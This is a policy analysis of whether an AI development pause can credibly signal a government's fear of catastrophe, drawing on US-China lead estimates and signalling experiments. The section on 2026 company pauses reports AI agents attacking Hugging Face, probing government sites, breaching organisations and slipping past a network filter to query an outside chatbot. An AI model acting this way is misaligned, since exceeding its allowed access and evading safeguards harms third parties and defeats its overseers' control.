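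People in a laboratory also seem to respond to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The maximum risk differed across three versions of the race, but unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition rather than with the level of risk or the participants' attitudes to risk. The experiment tested individuals rather than governments, and they bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Still, a frightened government might behave the same way if it saw its lead disappearing during its own pause.

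### How much of the American lead a pause would use up

Most estimates of the American lead over China compare when each country's models reached a similar standard. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months before releasing them.

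Other estimates differ partly because of what they measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. An independent index showed the gap holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, McGuire wrote in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

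The table shows what a pause would do to each estimate if American progress stopped completely and Chinese progress continued at its present rate.

| Source of estimate | American lead now | After a three-month pause | After a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3–6 months | Level, or US ahead by up to 3 months | China ahead by 6–9 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | US ahead by 1–4 months | China ahead by 5–8 months |
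| Epoch AI | About 7 months | US ahead by 4 months | China ahead by 5 months |
| CAISI | About 8 months | US ahead by 5 months | China ahead by 4 months |
| Epoch AI, with ChinaTalk's adjustment | About 9 months | US ahead by 6 months | China ahead by 3 months |

On these figures, the United States could probably spare three months but not twelve. The calculation may underestimate how much time it could spare, though, because Chinese companies get some of their progress from American ones. They train models on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. They also copy methods American companies have proven, and can buy training data more cheaply a few months after its release.

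ChinaTalk relies on an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP thinks top American labs should have a lead of about 13 months over Chinese ones because they have access to about 16 times as much computing power. Distillation lets Chinese companies recover about half of that lead. During an American pause, they would gradually run out of new things to copy. If copying moves them forward but doesn't change the speed of their own research, they would need about 13 months to pass today's American frontier on their own. A twelve-month pause would then end with the two countries roughly level. This is close to a best case for the United States, since what Chinese companies have already copied may also speed up their later research.

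Slowing AI research would give up less ground to a rival than stopping it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers a policy of running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. He puts the American advantage over China in compute at nine to one. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. By that estimate, the American lab could work at a little over half speed and still keep up. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not delay research if it prevented failed training runs and security incidents. His case depends on export controls continuing to work, and on China not gaining too much by pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

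### A pause that fits inside the lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He didn't propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

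1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also argued that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He wanted tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and the theft of models, partly to widen that lead. A wider lead would allow more time for safety work. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the American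 lead at well under a year.

The limit makes sense for avoiding exploitation, but it weakens the signal. The exploitation loss was 150 in the worked example, but it might be close to zero if a pause fits safely inside the lead. The ambitious state would then lose only about 90 from a full pause, less than the 120 it gains from being believed, so it would pause too. With the other numbers unchanged, a full pause separates the two types only if the exploitation loss is between 30 and 160. Below 30, the ambitious state would also pause, and above 160, the fearful state would refuse to.

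Even a pause with no risk of exploitation could convince a rival if the lost progress were valuable enough. If the AI that the state gave up were worth 150 instead of 100, an ambitious state would lose 140 by pausing, so it would not pause. But Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If he is right, pacing would appeal to an ambitious government as well as a frightened one. Many smaller safety measures have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. That is reassuring for Americans, but such a small sacrifice would do little to convince a rival.

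Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A company in first place has less to lose from a general slowdown, so its request is weaker evidence that it fears catastrophe. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

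A US pause might look like a bigger sacrifice to Chinese officials than to American ones. American officials who think their lead is eight months would see a three-month pause as giving up a modest part of it, while Chinese officials who accept the lower end of DeepSeek's estimate would see it as giving up the whole lead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the countries' best models at about 3%. Someone who took that figure seriously might consider even a short pause quite brave. But the state that pauses can't rely on its rival to overestimate the sacrifice.

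### The company pauses of 2026

The nearest recent examples of one-sided restraint came from companies. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It later paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that was preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

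A broader pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses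 and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. It released a new model on 1 September.

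There is little sign that competitors waited. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broader pause. Meta delayed a model, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns with the model itself. Release dates are weak evidence either way, because companies finish most training well before launch. A two-week pause also gave rivals little time to change their plans in response.

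Even if competitors had slowed down, a foreign government would have learned little about Washington's fears. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has reasons to stop them whether or not it worries about catastrophe, including lawsuits and angry customers. Company leaders may also call for rules to restrain their competitors. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about public calls for regulation, which in his model can relieve the pressure on firms to trade safety for speed.

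The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", but Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto described a fearful industry facing fearless governments. The American government could have sent its own signal by making a company's pause compulsory across the industry and accepting the economic damage.

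In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. The letter is evidence that many people close to the technology are worried. It would be evidence that the government is afraid only if the government made some sacrifice to act on it.

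### Making restraint harder to exploit

A government could limit its losses by pausing for short periods and renewing the pause if its rival responds. With a seven-month lead, it could pause twice for three months each time and still be about a month ahead, even if its rival never responded. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar series of small steps during the Cold War.

Renewing the restraint also makes the signal stronger. An ambitious state might give up three months of a seven-month lead for the chance to slow its rival, but it would be much more reluctant to give up the next three. The rival can protect itself by restraining itself in equally small steps, so that a state faking fear never gains much before it abandons its restraint.

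But a rival that knows the other government can sustain only two pauses may decide to wait until they are over. The result would be a war of attrition like the one in *Racing to Ruin*. Short pauses work better if the rival already has some interest in slowing down and mainly needs reassurance.

Conditional restraint, in which a government promises to limit its AI programme only if its rival does the same, removes most of the exploitation loss. But the offer may prove very little. An ambitious government that expects a refusal can make the offer without giving anything up and then blame its rival. An ambitious government in second place may make it in the hope that the leader accepts. The offer is most informative when it comes from the leader and the rival is likely to accept, because an ambitious leader would then have to give up some of its advantage.

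Amodei thinks any agreement with China would need either strong verification or terms so limited that a violation wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage. According to Kumari, the possible agreements Amodei describes range from bans on particular uses of AI to limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A broad slowdown would be much harder because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. The easiest agreements to make would therefore be the weakest evidence that a government fears AI catastrophe.

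Verification could make deeper restraint possible, but rivals can observe only part of AI development. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need buildings, power and huge numbers of chips. It is much harder to see what the chips are doing, because a company can use the same data centre to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Parrack's version of pacing would be especially hard to recognise from outside, because companies would continue to deploy AI while doing less research. A complete shutdown would be easier to spot, but it would cost far more.

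Watching for new models doesn't solve this, because a rival sees a release only after training is over, and American companies may keep a capable model internal for months. ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to learn from. A delay would be a poor signal, because American companies could keep improving their models in private, and Beijing might reasonably see it as a way to stop Chinese companies from catching up.

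In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, AI policy researcher Brundage suggests combining several sources of evidence. Governments could track computing power, allow inspections and reward whistleblowers who report secret data centres or companies that show auditors the wrong model. He is encouraged by the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. Similar trials could begin with commercial AI systems before anyone tried to inspect military ones.

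IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Chatham House, a British research institute, is more pessimistic, arguing that China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through international agreements. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside companies could see much more than a satellite, but Chinese officials would still have to trust people working inside American companies under American law.

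Perfect visibility may not be necessary, since Stafford and Trager found that their technology-sharing deals could survive when neither side could fully monitor the other. But those deals involve an exchange of knowledge, whereas a government that pauses alone gets nothing back if it fails to notice that its rival is still racing.

A government could instead open its own data centres to foreign inspectors before asking for anything in return. An ambitious state would be reluctant to do this because inspectors who can confirm what a company is training may also learn how. A fearful state has the same secrets to lose, so inspectors would have to see enough to confirm that it had slowed down, but not enough to help its rival catch up.

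## Experiments on whether observers believe costly signals

A pause can distinguish a fearful state from an ambitious one only if the officials watching it draw that inference. In the worked example, the rival knew what each type of state would give up by pausing and drew the right conclusion. Real observers have to notice the loss, work out which type of state would accept it, and then change their minds. Political scientists have tested whether people do this, mostly by describing an imaginary dispute to participants, varying what one country does to back up its words, and asking how much they believe that country.

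### How much a cost adds to credibility

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the reducible version, X would get the full amount back if it carried out its threat.

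Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives their average ratings.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost | Change from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

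Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs were no more convincing than no cost. The averages fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop. Quek links this to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. High sunk and tied-hands costs made signals more convincing. High installment costs may not have, since a difference of 0.35 would turn up about 15% of the time even if they had no effect. That is discouraging for a government that hopes to prove its fear by funding a safety institute every year.

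Reducible costs were the exception, because even a low one raised the average by almost a point. Quek tentatively suggests that participants found it natural for X to carry out the threat and get its money back.

All four threats in the first column of the table cost X nothing, so they should have been equally convincing, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The difference must come almost entirely from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost. Reducible costs gained the most partly because they started lowest. At the high level, their rating was almost the same as that of tied hands, and a low reducible cost was less convincing than a tied-hands threat with no penalty.

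A refundable deposit on an AI pause might still convince observers that the pause would last. It would give them little reason to think the government feared AI catastrophe, because an ambitious government that completed the pause would also get its deposit back. Quek asked participants what X would do, not what X believed.

Survey participants lose nothing by guessing wrong. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) instead used games with real incentives. Players randomly given high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But the players who received the signal were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. About half of them gave way to a threat that cost the sender nothing (51% online and 56% in a laboratory with participants from MIT).

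Senders in those games gave up only 2 points on the same ten-point scale to send the signal. Quek had still set the payoffs so that in equilibrium only a resolved sender would send it, and a receiver who thought the game through could have relied on it completely. Senders expected their sacrifice to convince receivers more than it did. A government that accepts a real loss to prove that it fears AI catastrophe could make the same mistake.

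### Leaders and committees

Ordinary Americans may be poor stand-ins for the people who decide how to respond to a rival. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) compared decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with the public. Participants in the survey experiment read scenarios in which a country sank costs or tied its hands, then judged its resolve. Both kinds of signal led both groups to see the country as more resolved, which is good evidence that politicians respond to costs in roughly the way other people do.

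However, the politicians' views of how credible a signal was varied with their general outlook on foreign policy. Their military and political experience made little difference. Two ministers could therefore hear the same briefing about a rival's AI pause and disagree about whether it was credible, and replacing them with more experienced ministers might not resolve the disagreement.

Government officials also tend to interpret signals as a group. In a large experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, small groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when they received new information. First impressions may therefore matter more in a committee than any signal that follows. That would make AI restraint less persuasive, because officials in Washington and Beijing formed their impressions of each other long before either government could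 point to an AI pause.

### Why reassurance meets more disbelief

Most of these experiments concern threats, whereas a government that restrains its AI programme is trying to reassure. Some evidence suggests that people demand more proof of goodwill than of hostility.

*Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment on how Americans interpret troop movements. When another state mobilised a small part of its army, participants took this as a credible sign of aggression, but when it removed even a large part, they didn't see this as conciliatory. If people read AI measures in the same way, a modest military programme could outweigh a substantial act of restraint. Hegseth's new Autonomous Warfare Command might then affect Beijing's view of US intentions more than a generous budget for testing AI models. But Chinese observers may not share the American participants' bias, so the experiment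 is better evidence of how Americans would read a Chinese pause than of how Beijing would read an American one.

Models of signalling assume that both sides know what a signal costs. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) questioned this assumption in two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The experiments tested for motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's existing views and finding fault with evidence that doesn't. The participants most willing to revise their beliefs about Iran were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed people's views further apart.

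Some invented numbers show how a costly signal can do this. Suppose a hawkish official thinks the rival has a 10% chance of being a fearful state, while a dovish colleague says 60%. The rival then adopts a restraint that both officials think a fearful state would have a 90% chance of adopting.

| | Hawk's belief afterwards | Dove's belief afterwards | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think an ambitious state would adopt it with probability 10% | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
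| The hawk thinks that probability is 80% | 11% | 93% | 82 points |

The officials began 50 points apart. If they agree on how much an ambitious state would sacrifice by restraining itself, seeing the restraint changes the hawk's view a lot and narrows the gap slightly. If the hawk thinks such a state would sacrifice little, the hawk's view hardly changes and the gap widens to 82 points. Both officials do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about the size of the sacrifice, so the hawk, the official it was most important to persuade, dismisses the signal.

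Greater restraint would help only if the hawk accepted that it required a greater sacrifice. A suspicious observer can usually find another explanation, such as that the rival's AI programme was having technical trouble anyway.

### What a record of restraint adds

A government's past conduct may be harder to explain away than a single gesture. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. An assurance here is a promise that a country won't face further punishment or demands if it gives in to a demand.

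Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China had military superiority in the region in half the scenarios, and the United States had it in the other half. Participants also learned that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands with Vietnam. In some versions China had kept to that deal, and in others it had pressed Vietnam for more.

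The researchers asked whether China would challenge American forces if Washington refused its demand, whether it would do so even if Washington accepted, and how firmly the United States should resist. The table shows how much each change in the scenario moved the average answer.

| Outcome | China is the stronger power | China kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
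| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

In an experiment by Cebul and colleagues, strength made China's threat more believable but its assurance less so. A country that leads in AI would probably face the same problem, because its lead makes its restraint generous but also makes people wonder what it will do later. In the experiment, a good record made up for this, with no sign that it helped a strong China less than a weak one. A good record also made participants about 13% less willing to resist.

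A good record had a real but small effect. It raised the average belief in China's assurance from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, or from slightly doubtful to almost exactly undecided. China's record accounted for only about 2% of the variation in participants' answers. However, the record consisted of a single episode, and a longer one might have been more persuasive.

A bad record could also make a government's promises harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues recall that before Muammar al-Gadhafi, Libya's ruler, dismantled his nuclear programme, he sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened against his government in 2011. A Chinese official who wanted a reason to distrust an American promise of AI restraint could cite that intervention.

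The record in the experiment was also directly relevant, since both disputes were about islands. But the United States and China have little history of making and keeping agreements to limit AI. An observer judging a new pause would have to rely on evidence from other areas, and an American might look at China's record in trade while a Chinese official looked at the latest US chip restrictions.

### What carries over to professed fear of AI

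None of these participants judged a measure that restrained AI, but some of the results probably still apply. Among both Israeli politicians and the American public, people with different outlooks interpreted the same signal differently, and nothing about this finding seems specific to armies or territory. The effect may even be stronger for AI, because there is more room to disagree about the cost of the signal.

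Quek gave participants the cost as a number on a scale with stated endpoints. Analysts of a troop withdrawal get no such number, but they can count the soldiers who leave. The cost of an AI pause is harder to measure because it is mainly progress that never happens. Estimates of the American lead also differ widely, so an official who already distrusts Washington can reasonably pick the largest and argue that a three-month pause gives up little.

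Quek also left the countries unnamed to remove the influence of national identity, earlier beliefs and reputation, which was a sensible way to isolate each kind of cost. But Beijing and Washington rely heavily on those influences when they judge each other, so the effects in Quek's table may be larger than those of any real AI measure.

Later events reveal less about whether a government was afraid than about whether it meant a threat. If X threatens to fight unless Z leaves the disputed territory, and Z stays, everyone soon finds out whether X meant it. But a government can complete a year-long pause without anyone learning whether it was afraid, because it might have paused for some other reason. These experiments are a safer guide to the narrower question of whether observers would expect a pause to last.

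The choice of participants is less of a problem than it seems, at least for politicians. Cebul and colleagues argue that elites usually think further ahead than the public, so they should care at least as much as the public about what a rival will do next. The results were similar among participants who more closely resembled policymakers. But a well-educated American survey respondent still differs greatly from an intelligence analyst or a Chinese party official. Analysts have more information and time, which could make them better at recognising real costs. They may also feel safer doubting a rival than vouching for it, since their country could lose the lead by trusting a rival that turns out to be racing.

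### An experiment on AI restraint

A survey experiment could test professed fear directly. American participants would judge a Chinese measure and Chinese participants an American one, with former officials and analysts in both samples as well as members of the public. Everyone would read the same warning from the rival's leader that AI might escape control. The researchers would then randomly vary what the rival did about it:

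- nothing beyond the speech
- ten years of funding for a safety institute
- a licensing law for its AI companies
- a three-month pause that it could end at will
- a twelve-month pause with a heavy penalty for ending it early

Before and after reading about the measure, participants would estimate the chance that the rival's leaders feared losing control of AI. They would also say how much the rival gave up by adopting the measure, and how likely a government without that fear would be to do the same. The last answer matters most because it shows whether participants think the measure distinguishes governments that have the fear from those that don't. Researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's answers and check whether the person had changed their estimate as much as those answers implied. This would help distinguish hawks who considered a pause a large sacrifice but didn't revise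 their estimate from hawks who considered it a small one.

The researchers could tell half the participants how many months of progress the government would give up under the measure and let the others guess. If the measure persuaded only the participants who were told, governments would have good reason to publish evidence of how much progress they are giving up, and to let someone the rival trusts check it.

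Judging from the spread of Quek's results, such a study would need roughly 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for installment costs. Quek had around 140 per group, too few to detect it reliably. No one will recruit 500 senior officials per group, so the sample of officials could show only large effects, and smaller ones would have to be tested on the public sample.

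A wargame could also test how senders behave, which surveys leave out. Organisers would privately tell some teams that their own AI programme was dangerous and others that it was safe, much as Quek randomly assigned resolve. Each team would decide whether to restrain its programme, and an opposing team would guess what it had been told. If only the teams told of danger paused, but their opponents still couldn't identify them, the problem would be how observers interpret the signal. If both kinds of team paused, the problem would be the signal itself, because a pause wouldn't show what a team had been told.

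For a government planning to restrain its AI programme, the main lesson of the existing experiments is that a signal's cost depends partly on how the receiver sees it. Besides working out what its own treasury or laboratories would lose, the government has to find out which sacrifices its rival's sceptics would recognise as costly, and those may not be the ones that hurt most at home.

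## Evidence on whether publics and parties punish broken restraint pledges

An AI pause is harder to fake if someone would impose a heavy penalty for ending it early. That would probably be the voters in a democracy and the senior officials who could remove a leader in a one-party state.

Political scientists have studied for three decades whether publics and parties punish leaders who break their word to other countries. Most of the studies concern leaders who threaten to use force and then don't. A government that abandons an AI pause instead breaks a promise to hold back and competes harder, which many people at home may welcome.

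### Why elections might make a promise more believable

The idea that elections make a state's commitments more credible owes much to Fearon's 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader keeps choosing whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. A leader who doesn't care enough about the dispute to fight should therefore back down early, so an opponent can infer that one who stays is more likely to be willing to fight. If voters can remove their leaders, a democratic leader has more to lose by backing down, so escalation by a democracy should be more informative.

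Reiter recounts that after 1945 the diplomat George Kennan and other American strategists had the opposite concern. They feared that democratic publics would refuse to bear the burdens of war and so encourage presidents to abandon their commitments. The two views are compatible, since voters might punish a leader for breaking a promise and also for keeping one that had become burdensome.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence of the public penalty. Participants in his survey experiments read that one country had invaded its neighbour. Some learned that the US president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had threatened to send troops and then hadn't. The empty threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation. According to Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing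 Out or Backing In?* (2015), 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's saying one thing and doing another. Excluding those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation lowers the figure to 61%.

### Consistency against policy

Tomz compared two ways of arriving at the same outcome. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that this doesn't show how the political penalty for backing down compares with the penalty for going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that recorded presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war. A leader deciding whether to keep a promise needs that wider comparison. If a president would lose 16 points of approval by ending an AI pause but 20 by continuing it, because people blamed the pause for lost jobs or a lost lead, he would still end the pause even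 though the audience cost was real.

People may also object to the policy more than to the inconsistency. A dove who reads about an empty threat may disapprove of the president for making the threat at all, while a hawk may disapprove because he didn't send the troops. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) tried to separate objections to policy from objections to inconsistency with a survey on trade. Respondents read arguments for and against new trade barriers, learned what their leader had decided and said whether they approved. For some, the argument against the barriers was that they would break an international agreement.

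Across the whole sample, learning of the broken agreement lowered approval significantly. But the drop came from people who had no opinion on trade, while those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted much less. Chaudoin illustrates the point with Kenya, which ratified the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2005. When the court later pursued six Kenyan politicians over election violence, 82% of people in the Nyanza region said they were happy about it, compared with 44% in the Central region. Kenya's promise covered both regions, but people's loyalties to the accused differed.

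Americans who thought an AI pause was foolish would probably not punish a president for ending it, even if he had promised Beijing he would keep it, while those who were frightened of AI would be angry at him for ending it even if he had promised nothing. The promise would mainly influence people who hadn't made up their minds, and there may be fewer of them as AI affects more jobs and electricity bills.

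In Chaudoin's follow-up experiment, the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law turned people against a treaty-violating policy more than inconsistency did. The public might therefore defend a pause written into a treaty more strongly than one announced in a speech. The rival could also supply part of the penalty for breaking the pause by saying in advance how it would retaliate.

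### The missing cases in the historical record

The political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of them. Leaders avoided unambiguous commitments because they thought them imprudent. Publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about its consistency, and they cared about national honour whether or not their leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents also did not reason about democratic politics as the theory assumes.

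During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced a blockade on television, which should have convinced the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Kennedy couldn't easily retreat. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites research by Marc Trachtenberg indicating that Khrushchev didn't take American domestic politics seriously. If officials in Beijing thought the same way, an American president could face severe punishment for breaking an AI pause and still gain no credibility from that risk.

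Defenders of the theory reply that the strongest cases are missing from the historical record. A leader who expects heavy punishment will avoid making a rash threat, and an opponent who expects it may give in before there is a crisis to study. This is a reasonable explanation for why so few punished leaders can be found, but it does less to explain the case of Khrushchev, who was already in a crisis and had reason to pay attention.

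### Audiences in a one-party state

A leader who doesn't face elections can still lose office. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that autocratic leaders face audience costs when elites have the incentive and ability to coordinate against them, and when foreign governments can see that this might happen. She concludes that most types of autocracy can generate costs as high as those in democracies.

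China meets only some of these conditions. Its Communist Party has thousands of senior officials with a stake in national policy. But a leader who controls promotions and the security services can make it dangerous for them to coordinate, and the removal of the presidential term limit in 2018 ended a regular occasion for replacing Xi. Foreign officials would also struggle to see a revolt coming, because they might not learn for years, if ever, that a broken AI pledge had infuriated the Politburo.

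Public protest is easier to see. Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese foreign policy, argues that Beijing uses nationalist demonstrations as signals. The government can usually stop them early. Allowing them risks the crowds turning on the government and makes it harder for leaders to compromise. Stopping them shows a willingness to ease tensions. Beijing allowed protests after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and prevented them after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001.

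This mechanism helps a government show that it can't give way. For it to work for an AI pause, crowds would have to demand that China keep its restraint while the United States pulled ahead. Nationalists are unlikely to demand this and are more likely to protest against the pause.

Survey experiments suggest that the Chinese public objects when its leaders back down. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston gave Chinese participants a hypothetical crisis over disputed islands and tested ways the government could justify backing down. Some justifications, such as an appeal to China's peaceful identity, reduced disapproval.

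Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one with an invented scenario and one that reminded people of recent events. Participants disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague tough talk even when the government took no action afterward. Approval also rose when the government justified present restraint by promising future success.

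That last result is a problem for an AI pause. A Chinese leader could make a pause popular, and so easier to sustain, by telling the public that it would help China win later. But an American official would fear exactly that, and the argument would make the pause look to foreign governments like an ambitious state's tactic.

Foreign observers may nevertheless find autocracies' commitments somewhat credible. In October 2025, Takei and colleagues asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader demanding that a US military base be removed from a neighbouring country. In some versions the leader threatened to attack and then did nothing. The Americans then estimated whether the leader's own people would approve.

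Participants expected the empty threat to cut the leader's approval by 27 percentage points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The threat also made an attack seem more likely by similar amounts, 22 and 24 points. Participants evidently didn't think a leader needed elections to face a domestic audience. They may have overestimated how freely people in a dictatorship can express disapproval, but a threat's credibility depends on what the observer believes. The experiment can't show whether Chinese officials believe in American audience costs.

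### When a leader breaks a promise to hold back

The closest evidence on restraint comes from Levy and colleagues, who adapted Tomz's invasion scenario in 2014 for 2,226 Americans. They noticed that earlier studies had treated a decision to stay out as final, although leaders often change their minds. Woodrow Wilson, for example, campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and later asked Congress to declare war. In some versions of the new scenario, the president said that the country would stay out and then sent troops, which they call "backing in". In others, the president threatened to intervene and then "backed out". Some of the presidents who changed course also cited new information, supported by military experts.

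| What the president said at first | What the president did | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

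Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who took the same final action. The penalty was 22 points for backing out (promising to intervene, then staying out) and 12 points for backing in (promising to stay out, then intervening). People who disapproved worried mainly that other countries would no longer believe American promises.

Once a president has threatened to intervene, breaking his word lowers his approval by 24 points in the same table, from 53% to 29%. Breaking a promise to stay out lowers it by only 10 points, from 51% to 41%, so the promise binds him less than the threat does. The 10-point penalty disappears if he can cite new information.

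An excuse of this kind would be easy to find during an AI pause. A president could say that intelligence agencies had discovered a secret Chinese training run, and voters could not check. Levy and colleagues later tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty on its own. An ambitious government could plan the excuse before it announced the pause.

Participants may also have supplied their own excuses for the president. Even when the survey mentioned no new information, they were somewhat more likely to assume he had received some if he had entered a conflict after pledging to stay out. Levy and colleagues also suspect that participants understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". Voters might find it harder to miss or excuse a violation of a more exact AI pledge, one that stated the size of model the government would not train, the end date and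 the only grounds for leaving early.

Even the modest penalty for backing in may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in summer 2021. Americans again punished a president who backed out of a threat, but they were no less supportive of a president who backed in than of a consistent one. In a separate experiment, however, Quek found a penalty for breaking a commitment to peace. On this evidence, a leader who abandons restraint may lose little or no support.

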